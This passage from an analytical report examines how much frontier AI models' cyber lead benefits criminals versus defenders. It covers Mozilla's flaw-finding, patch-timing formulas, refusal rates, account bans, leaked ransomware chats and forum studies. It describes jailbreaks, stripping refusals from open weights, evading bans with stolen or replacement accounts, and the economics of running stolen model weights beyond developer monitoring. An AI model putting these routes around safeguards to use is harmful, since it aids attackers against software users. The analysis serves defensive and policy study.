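The same lead can help defenders if they get the stronger model first. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them as serious, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Part of this increase came from better tools around the model. Mozilla's earlier experiments with language models produced too many false alarms. Its newer system has a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which filters out most of the false alarms. Mozilla found serious flaws this way with Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos Preview, and reports that stronger models improved every stage of the process.

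Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate what such an improvement is worth:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

Suppose a model produces reports of software flaws for $5 each, and a person checks each one for $100. If 10% are genuine, each confirmed flaw costs $1,050. If a better model raises the share to 50%, the cost falls to $210. Doubling the price of the better model's reports to $10 would raise that only to $220, because most of the cost is people's time. A frontier model may therefore be worth its price to a software maker even if a cheap open-weight model finds many of the same flaws.

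Attackers save in the same way, but they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to fix as many as they can. But each fix removes the flaw for everyone. If an open-weight model later becomes as good as Mythos Preview, it will find fewer flaws in the code Mozilla has already searched.

The head start was shorter than expected. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived about three months later. By then, according to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, though these had not necessarily been fixed. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and most open-source projects have far fewer contributors.

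Open-weight models were also available to defenders without early access to Mythos Preview. Axios reports that Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of which it considers critical or high in severity. Z.ai also offers to scan the code of open-source projects.

GLM-5.3 still broke into every Firefox version that Ament and colleagues tested, five months after Mozilla's record month of fixes. The attacks exploited flaws revealed by newly published fixes, so publishing more fixes can help attackers unless the updates reach users quickly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but each attack took less than two days.

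Mozilla had more lasting success with changes to the browser's design. After several researchers escaped the sandbox in similar ways, Mozilla blocked that whole type of escape instead of fixing each flaw separately. According to its records, models later tried the same kind of escape many times and failed. Such a design change spares users from installing repeated fixes and can remain effective against future models.

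Organisations that run other companies' software benefit from a fix only when they install it. According to Axios, they often have to test an update first to make sure it doesn't crash their systems, and many updates require them to shut something down. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations' record of fixing flaws got worse during Verizon's study period, while attacks through those flaws increased.

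The patch window formula can also show how much of their head start defenders lose. Suppose defenders have a model 150 days before criminals have an equal one, which is within the gap of four to seven months that UK AISI measured. If the software maker needs 60 days to find a flaw and publish the fix, its customers have 90 days to install it. Customers who halve the number of vulnerable machines every 30 days still have 12.5% of them unpatched when the criminals catch up. Customers who take 180 days to halve the number still have 71% unpatched.

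Doubling the lead to 300 days would reduce the slower customers' share to about 40%. If the number of vulnerable machines halved every 60 days instead of every 180, the share would fall to about 35% with no change in the lead.

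## Which models criminals use, and why

Criminals often cannot use the best model. Its developer may offer it only to selected organisations, refuse criminals' requests or close their accounts. An open-weight model avoids most of these obstacles, but somebody has to host it. Leaked chats and forum posts show criminals using both closed and open-weight models, but their choices are weak evidence on whether the frontier lead earns them money.

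### Restricted release

A developer can keep a model from most criminals by restricting who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On CAISI's exploit-building test, this restriction kept almost half of the frontier lead from them. Mythos Preview scored 36 points higher than the open-weight GLM-5.2, while GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, scored about 20 points higher.

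In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 produced only one exploit that took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, so by that measure the restriction covered almost the whole lead.

A criminal could get around the restriction by stealing a login from an organisation that has access or by paying one of its employees for help. Each organisation that joins the programme adds more logins to steal.

### Refusals

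CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, to test whether models would refuse them. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round refusals. The jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

The same model never refused the exploit-building tasks, probably because they did not mention a crime and security researchers do such work legitimately. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent exploit development or offensive operations.

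Such tests show only what a criminal can get from an open-weight model by asking, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Criminals sometimes get past closed models' refusals too.

How much refusals matter depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a closed model refuses a share r of requests and otherwise succeeds with probability p₁, while an open model never refuses and succeeds with probability p₂. Someone who can use only one of them does better with the closed model if

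(1 − r) × p₁ > p₂

The lead disappears when r reaches 1 − p₂/p₁. The table applies this formula to test results from earlier sections, treating each score as a probability of success.

| Task | Open model | Closed model | Refusal rate that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | 75% (GLM-5.2) | 81% (GPT-5.5) | 7% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39% (GLM-5.2) | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 44% |
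| Rewriting programs in another language | 42% (GLM-5.2) | 78% (GPT-5.5) | 47% |
| Taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0% (Kimi K3) | 49% (average of the most capable models) | 100% |

A few refusals are enough to cancel the lead in routine programming, but a lead in browser exploits survives almost constant refusals.

Many criminals can use both models and send whatever the closed one refuses to the open one. Their gain from the closed model is then

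(1 − r) × (p₁ − p₂)

before costs. If a closed model refused half of the program-rewriting requests, it would still add 18 percentage points. Affiliates of the INC and Gentlemen ransomware groups had both Claude Opus and Kimi, so they could have worked this way.

### Bans and replacement accounts

A developer that notices misuse can also close the account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* argues that an attack run through a closed model stops once the developer revokes access. Google cut off the people who made PROMPTFLUX, but the Ethiopian hacker kept access to two closed models through at least 14 break-ins.

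AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre study, that the companies generally do not release the underlying data. A count of banned accounts would not show how well monitoring works unless we also knew how many criminals it missed. The reports also cannot show which models criminals prefer, because each company sees only the people who use its own services. A criminal who runs Qwen on a rented server, for example, does not appear in figures from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

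Bans raise a criminal's cost per task. If, to use invented numbers, a replacement account costs $50 and lasts for 1,000 phishing emails, bans add five cents to the cost of each email. In the earlier calculation, one extra percentage point of clicks brought in 3.2 cents per email, so the closed model would have to raise the click rate by about 1.6 percentage points just to cover that cost.

The same expense would matter little to a ransomware affiliate. Losing ten such accounts during one attack would cost $500, while an affiliate of The Gentlemen would keep $90,000 of a $100,000 ransom. A ban could still disrupt an intrusion if it stopped an agent at a critical moment. The developer also keeps records that may identify the attacker, as happened to an Iranian group that gave Gemini its server address.

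### The cost of running an open model

A criminal who wants no monitoring has to run the model privately, and the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. Nvidia's H200, one of the processors CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 20 of them.

Renting 20 processors at an assumed $3 an hour each costs about $43,000 a month, well above the $23,900 that the INC and Gentlemen affiliates spent on AI for their whole operation. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the bill, usually with some loss of quality. Smaller models cost far less.

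Most users avoid this bill by paying a hosting company for each request. The company keeps its processors busy by serving many customers at once, so each pays only a small part of the cost. It can still cut off a customer, but it may be less strict than the developer of a closed model, as Epoch AI's researchers found when they had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox.

### What The Gentlemen said about AI

The best record of how a ransomware group chooses its models is the internal chats of The Gentlemen, which leaked in May 2026. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) attributes to the group about 10% of the ransomware victims publicly claimed between January and mid-May (328 of 3,349). Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analyses 3,366 messages from November 2025 to April 2026.

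| Purpose | Model | What the leak shows |
|---|---|---|
| Building the group's control panel | Not named | The administrator reported finishing it in three days with AI |
| Coding and technical questions | DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi | The administrator considered them the most effective |
| Content without refusals | An altered version of Qwen 3.5 | A member recommended it |
| Sorting stolen data | An uncensored model on rented processors | A member proposed it |
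| Writing to victims in negotiations | GPT and Claude | The administrator recommended them |
| Designing the logo | ChatGPT | The image file names it as the tool |

Using AI to sort stolen data could have been valuable. KELA reports that the member wanted a model to work through hundreds of gigabytes of it and help find ways into other systems. Ransom-ISAC's timeline lists the processors as rented in April 2026, but the message it quotes is only a suggestion to rent them. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), the member admitted having no idea how to do it, and the plan seems to have gone no further.

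DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi have open weights, but their developers also offer them as online services, so the group may not have run them on its own machines. KELA lists Z.ai's chat website among the tools that members discussed. A criminal who uses such a website is visible to the company behind it, just as a ChatGPT user is visible to OpenAI.

Ransom-ISAC thinks criminals are interested in local models because they want to avoid records and bans. That may be right, but the member who recommended the altered Qwen model praised it for never refusing and did not mention secrecy.

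Members also disagreed about how useful AI was. The administrator warned that a person still has to understand and correct the code, and another member complained that the AI gave useless advice. Ransom-ISAC found no sign in the chats of AI-written malware, automated exploitation or AI agents moving through networks.

The chats are only a small sample of the group's work. Check Point Research obtained about 44 megabytes, while the seller displayed a collection of roughly 16 gigabytes. The records of affiliates using agents against their victims came from other exposed servers, so people around the group may have used agents even though none appear in these chats.

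### What forum users buy and discuss

Hughes and colleagues studied a wider and mostly less professional group. They searched an archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Most people who adopted AI used mainstream products. Forum users actively traded accounts for the main chatbots and asked for help evading bans. Many kept reaching their usage limits and wanted cheap premium accounts.

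AI products advertised for crime attracted a lot of interest, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. People who appeared to be the developers of one well-known product eventually described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model.

Such products often share the same few models. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lin and others, which found that 212 services selling jailbroken models relied on just eight underlying systems between them. The number of criminal AI brands is therefore a poor guide to how many different models criminals use.

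From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open models they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because no developer can update the model. They generally found these models slower, demanding to run and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to limit large-scale misuse by beginners, even though determined people can get round them.

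The complaint about quality is now at least a year old. An open model from late 2026 would probably satisfy many of the people who rejected the open models of 2024 and 2025.

AI also did little to turn beginners into capable criminals. Criminals who could already program used it to save time on ordinary coding, but beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. The researchers saw the clearest effects in spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. They advised governments and companies not to panic.

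The researchers' data cannot show whether criminals discuss open models more than closed ones, because they counted mentions of only six products, all commercial services such as Claude, Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT appeared in the most threads. The forums are also open to anyone, so they reveal little about closed ransomware groups. A criminal with a profitable method has good reason not to post it, although the researchers argue that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible market in tools and guides.

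The data end in December 2025, before most of the known intrusions by AI agents. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, from July 2026, includes views from two security firms. Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which require considerable skill and computing power. Meredith Burkart of Halcyon described underground markets that sell both jailbroken frontier models and homemade models.

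Walton gave no figures to support the comparison. Expel, Halcyon, Check Point, KELA and Sophos all sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about criminals using AI. Their quotations from leaked chats are better evidence than their general statements about the threat, because other analysts with the same files can check the quotations.

### Did AI play a part in 84% of ransomware attacks?

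In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims. The security firm Semperis got the figure by polling 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries.

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* instead describes the figure as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". The two shares can differ because 69% of respondents reported being targeted more than once within a year. The report also gives a much lower figure of 40% for the share of respondents who were victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack.

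Part of the difference may come from attacks on AI systems. Among victims, 44% said the attackers had exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems. The 40% and the 44% add up to exactly 84%, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the headline figure combines them. An intruder who takes over a company's AI assistant may not use a language model for the attack, so such cases are not evidence of which models criminals choose.

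Victims also have little way of knowing whether an attacker used AI. They see an email, a login or an encrypted file, any of which a person could have produced without AI. Even Bitdefender's researchers, who studied one attacker's commands closely, could not be sure how the attacker had used AI. The survey therefore mostly measures what security staff believe happened.

A loose definition of "AI-linked" can produce a very high count of attacks. The ransomware group The Gentlemen used ChatGPT for its logo and AI for its control panel. If that is enough to link its attacks to AI, then all of its victims count, and they make up about a tenth of publicly claimed ransomware victims in early 2026. Most of those attacks could have gone the same way without a language model.

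TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* describes an earlier claim of this kind, in a working paper that linked 80.83% of recorded ransomware events to AI. MIT's business school withdrew the paper, which executives from a security company had co-written. Outside experts criticised it for making claims without evidence.

Proofpoint (2026), which sells email security, surveyed 953 professionals. Among those whose organisations had been affected by ransomware, 65% thought AI had made the attack more effective, though few of them can know how it would have gone without AI.

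Semperis' own data don't show that victims have become easier to extort. The share of organisations that paid a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Better backups or stricter policies could explain the fall even if AI made the attacks more effective.

The Cambridge study covers different people and an earlier period, so it does not disprove the 84% claim. Criminals may have adopted AI widely during 2026. But even if the figure were accurate, it would not show whether they use frontier models or free ones that run on a laptop.

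### Does choosing a closed model mean that the lead pays?

If Walton is right that hackers prefer Claude and ChatGPT, the reason may be that these models earn them more money or that they are more convenient. A closed model works in a browser within minutes, and a criminal who uses a stolen account does not pay for it. Walton's own explanation, that open models take skill and computing power, is about convenience. If that explanation is correct, many hackers would keep using closed models even if open ones were equally capable.

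Several of criminals' known choices of model are hard to explain by the lead of frontier models. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY used small, cheap versions of Gemini when Google had stronger ones. The Gentlemen's administrator preferred Chinese models for coding, although frontier models have a clear advantage on large programming tasks. The same person recommended GPT and Claude for negotiation text, where an open model would probably do nearly as well.

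The control panel may have been easy enough for any good model. Price, refusals or access from Russia could have mattered too. These were casual remarks by one person, so they show only that a successful criminal does not always choose the model that performs best on the task.

The dates when criminals switch models could provide better evidence. If the lead matters to those who build exploits, they will probably move to a new frontier model soon after its release, especially after a jump like the one in April 2026. If convenience matters more, they will probably stay with the chatbot they know and often use its older or cheaper versions.

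Prices on underground markets would also help. The best comparison is between two accounts with the same company, one with the newest model and one limited to an older model. Both are equally convenient, so if buyers keep paying more for the newest model, they probably value its ability. Comparing a stolen ChatGPT account with a rented server for Qwen would be less informative, because the price of the account also depends on how easily thieves can get one.

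Hughes and colleagues similarly propose tracking what sellers charge for AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent, as a measure of how well some safeguards work. If safeguards become harder to overcome, the price should rise. The same method could measure what access to a frontier model is worth for fraud or intrusion.

Investigators who seize a gang's records could also test how much the lead matters by comparing the gang's income before and after a ban made it switch from closed models to an open one. If income barely changed, the lead was worth little to that gang. Investigators would need many such cases, because a single payment can make a large difference to a ransomware group's income.

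Criminals' past choices of model are a poor guide to what they could earn with a restricted model like Mythos Preview, because they have never been able to use one.

### What stolen weights would add

A criminal who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring, filters or bans. The refusals trained into the model would remain at first, but a skilled thief could remove them, as with an open-weight model.

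How much a thief gains from stealing a model's weights depends on whether the developer sells the model to the public. If it does, a resold account already gives access to most of the model's abilities, and the weights mainly let the thief avoid safeguards. If the developer restricts the model, the weights provide abilities that no ordinary account does.

The thief would also have to run the model. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, but suppose one needs processors costing $43,000 a month, as Kimi K3 does. The invented gang whose success rate rose from 0% to 50% took in $100,000 a month with a frontier model. It would keep $57,000 of that if it ran a stolen model, or $95,000 if it used an ordinary account at $5,000 a month. Stealing the weights would make sense for this gang only if it could not get or keep an account.

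The advantage would also be short. In 2026, open-weight models took roughly four to seven months after a frontier model's release to match its cyber capabilities. If the gang obtains the weights two months after release and needs another month to get them running, it has one to four months left to use its advantage. At $57,000 a month, it would earn $57,000 to $228,000 before paying for the theft. After that, an open-weight model could do the same work, and others would have it too.

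AISI has warned that defenders have a "short window" before current frontier cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Jack Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). A theft soon after release would shorten that window, but only for the people the thief chose to attack or share the model with.

Stolen weights alone may also perform worse than the developer's service, which includes software that gives the model tools and manages long tasks. For example, GPT-5.5 relied on OpenAI's own coding tool in its one full takeover of Chrome's JavaScript engine. A thief would have to steal or rebuild such software and would not receive later improvements to the model.

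A thief could spread the running costs by selling access. If 20 gangs shared the server, each would pay about $2,150 a month, less than the hypothetical gang pays for a legitimate account. Markets for jailbroken models already have customers for such a service. But the thief would have to keep a large server online while the developer and the police searched for it, and each new customer could lead them to it.

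An extortion group that stole a model might earn more by demanding money from the developer than by running the model. Such groups usually threaten to publish what they steal. If the group published the model, every criminal with enough hardware could run it, and the group would lose any advantage over them.
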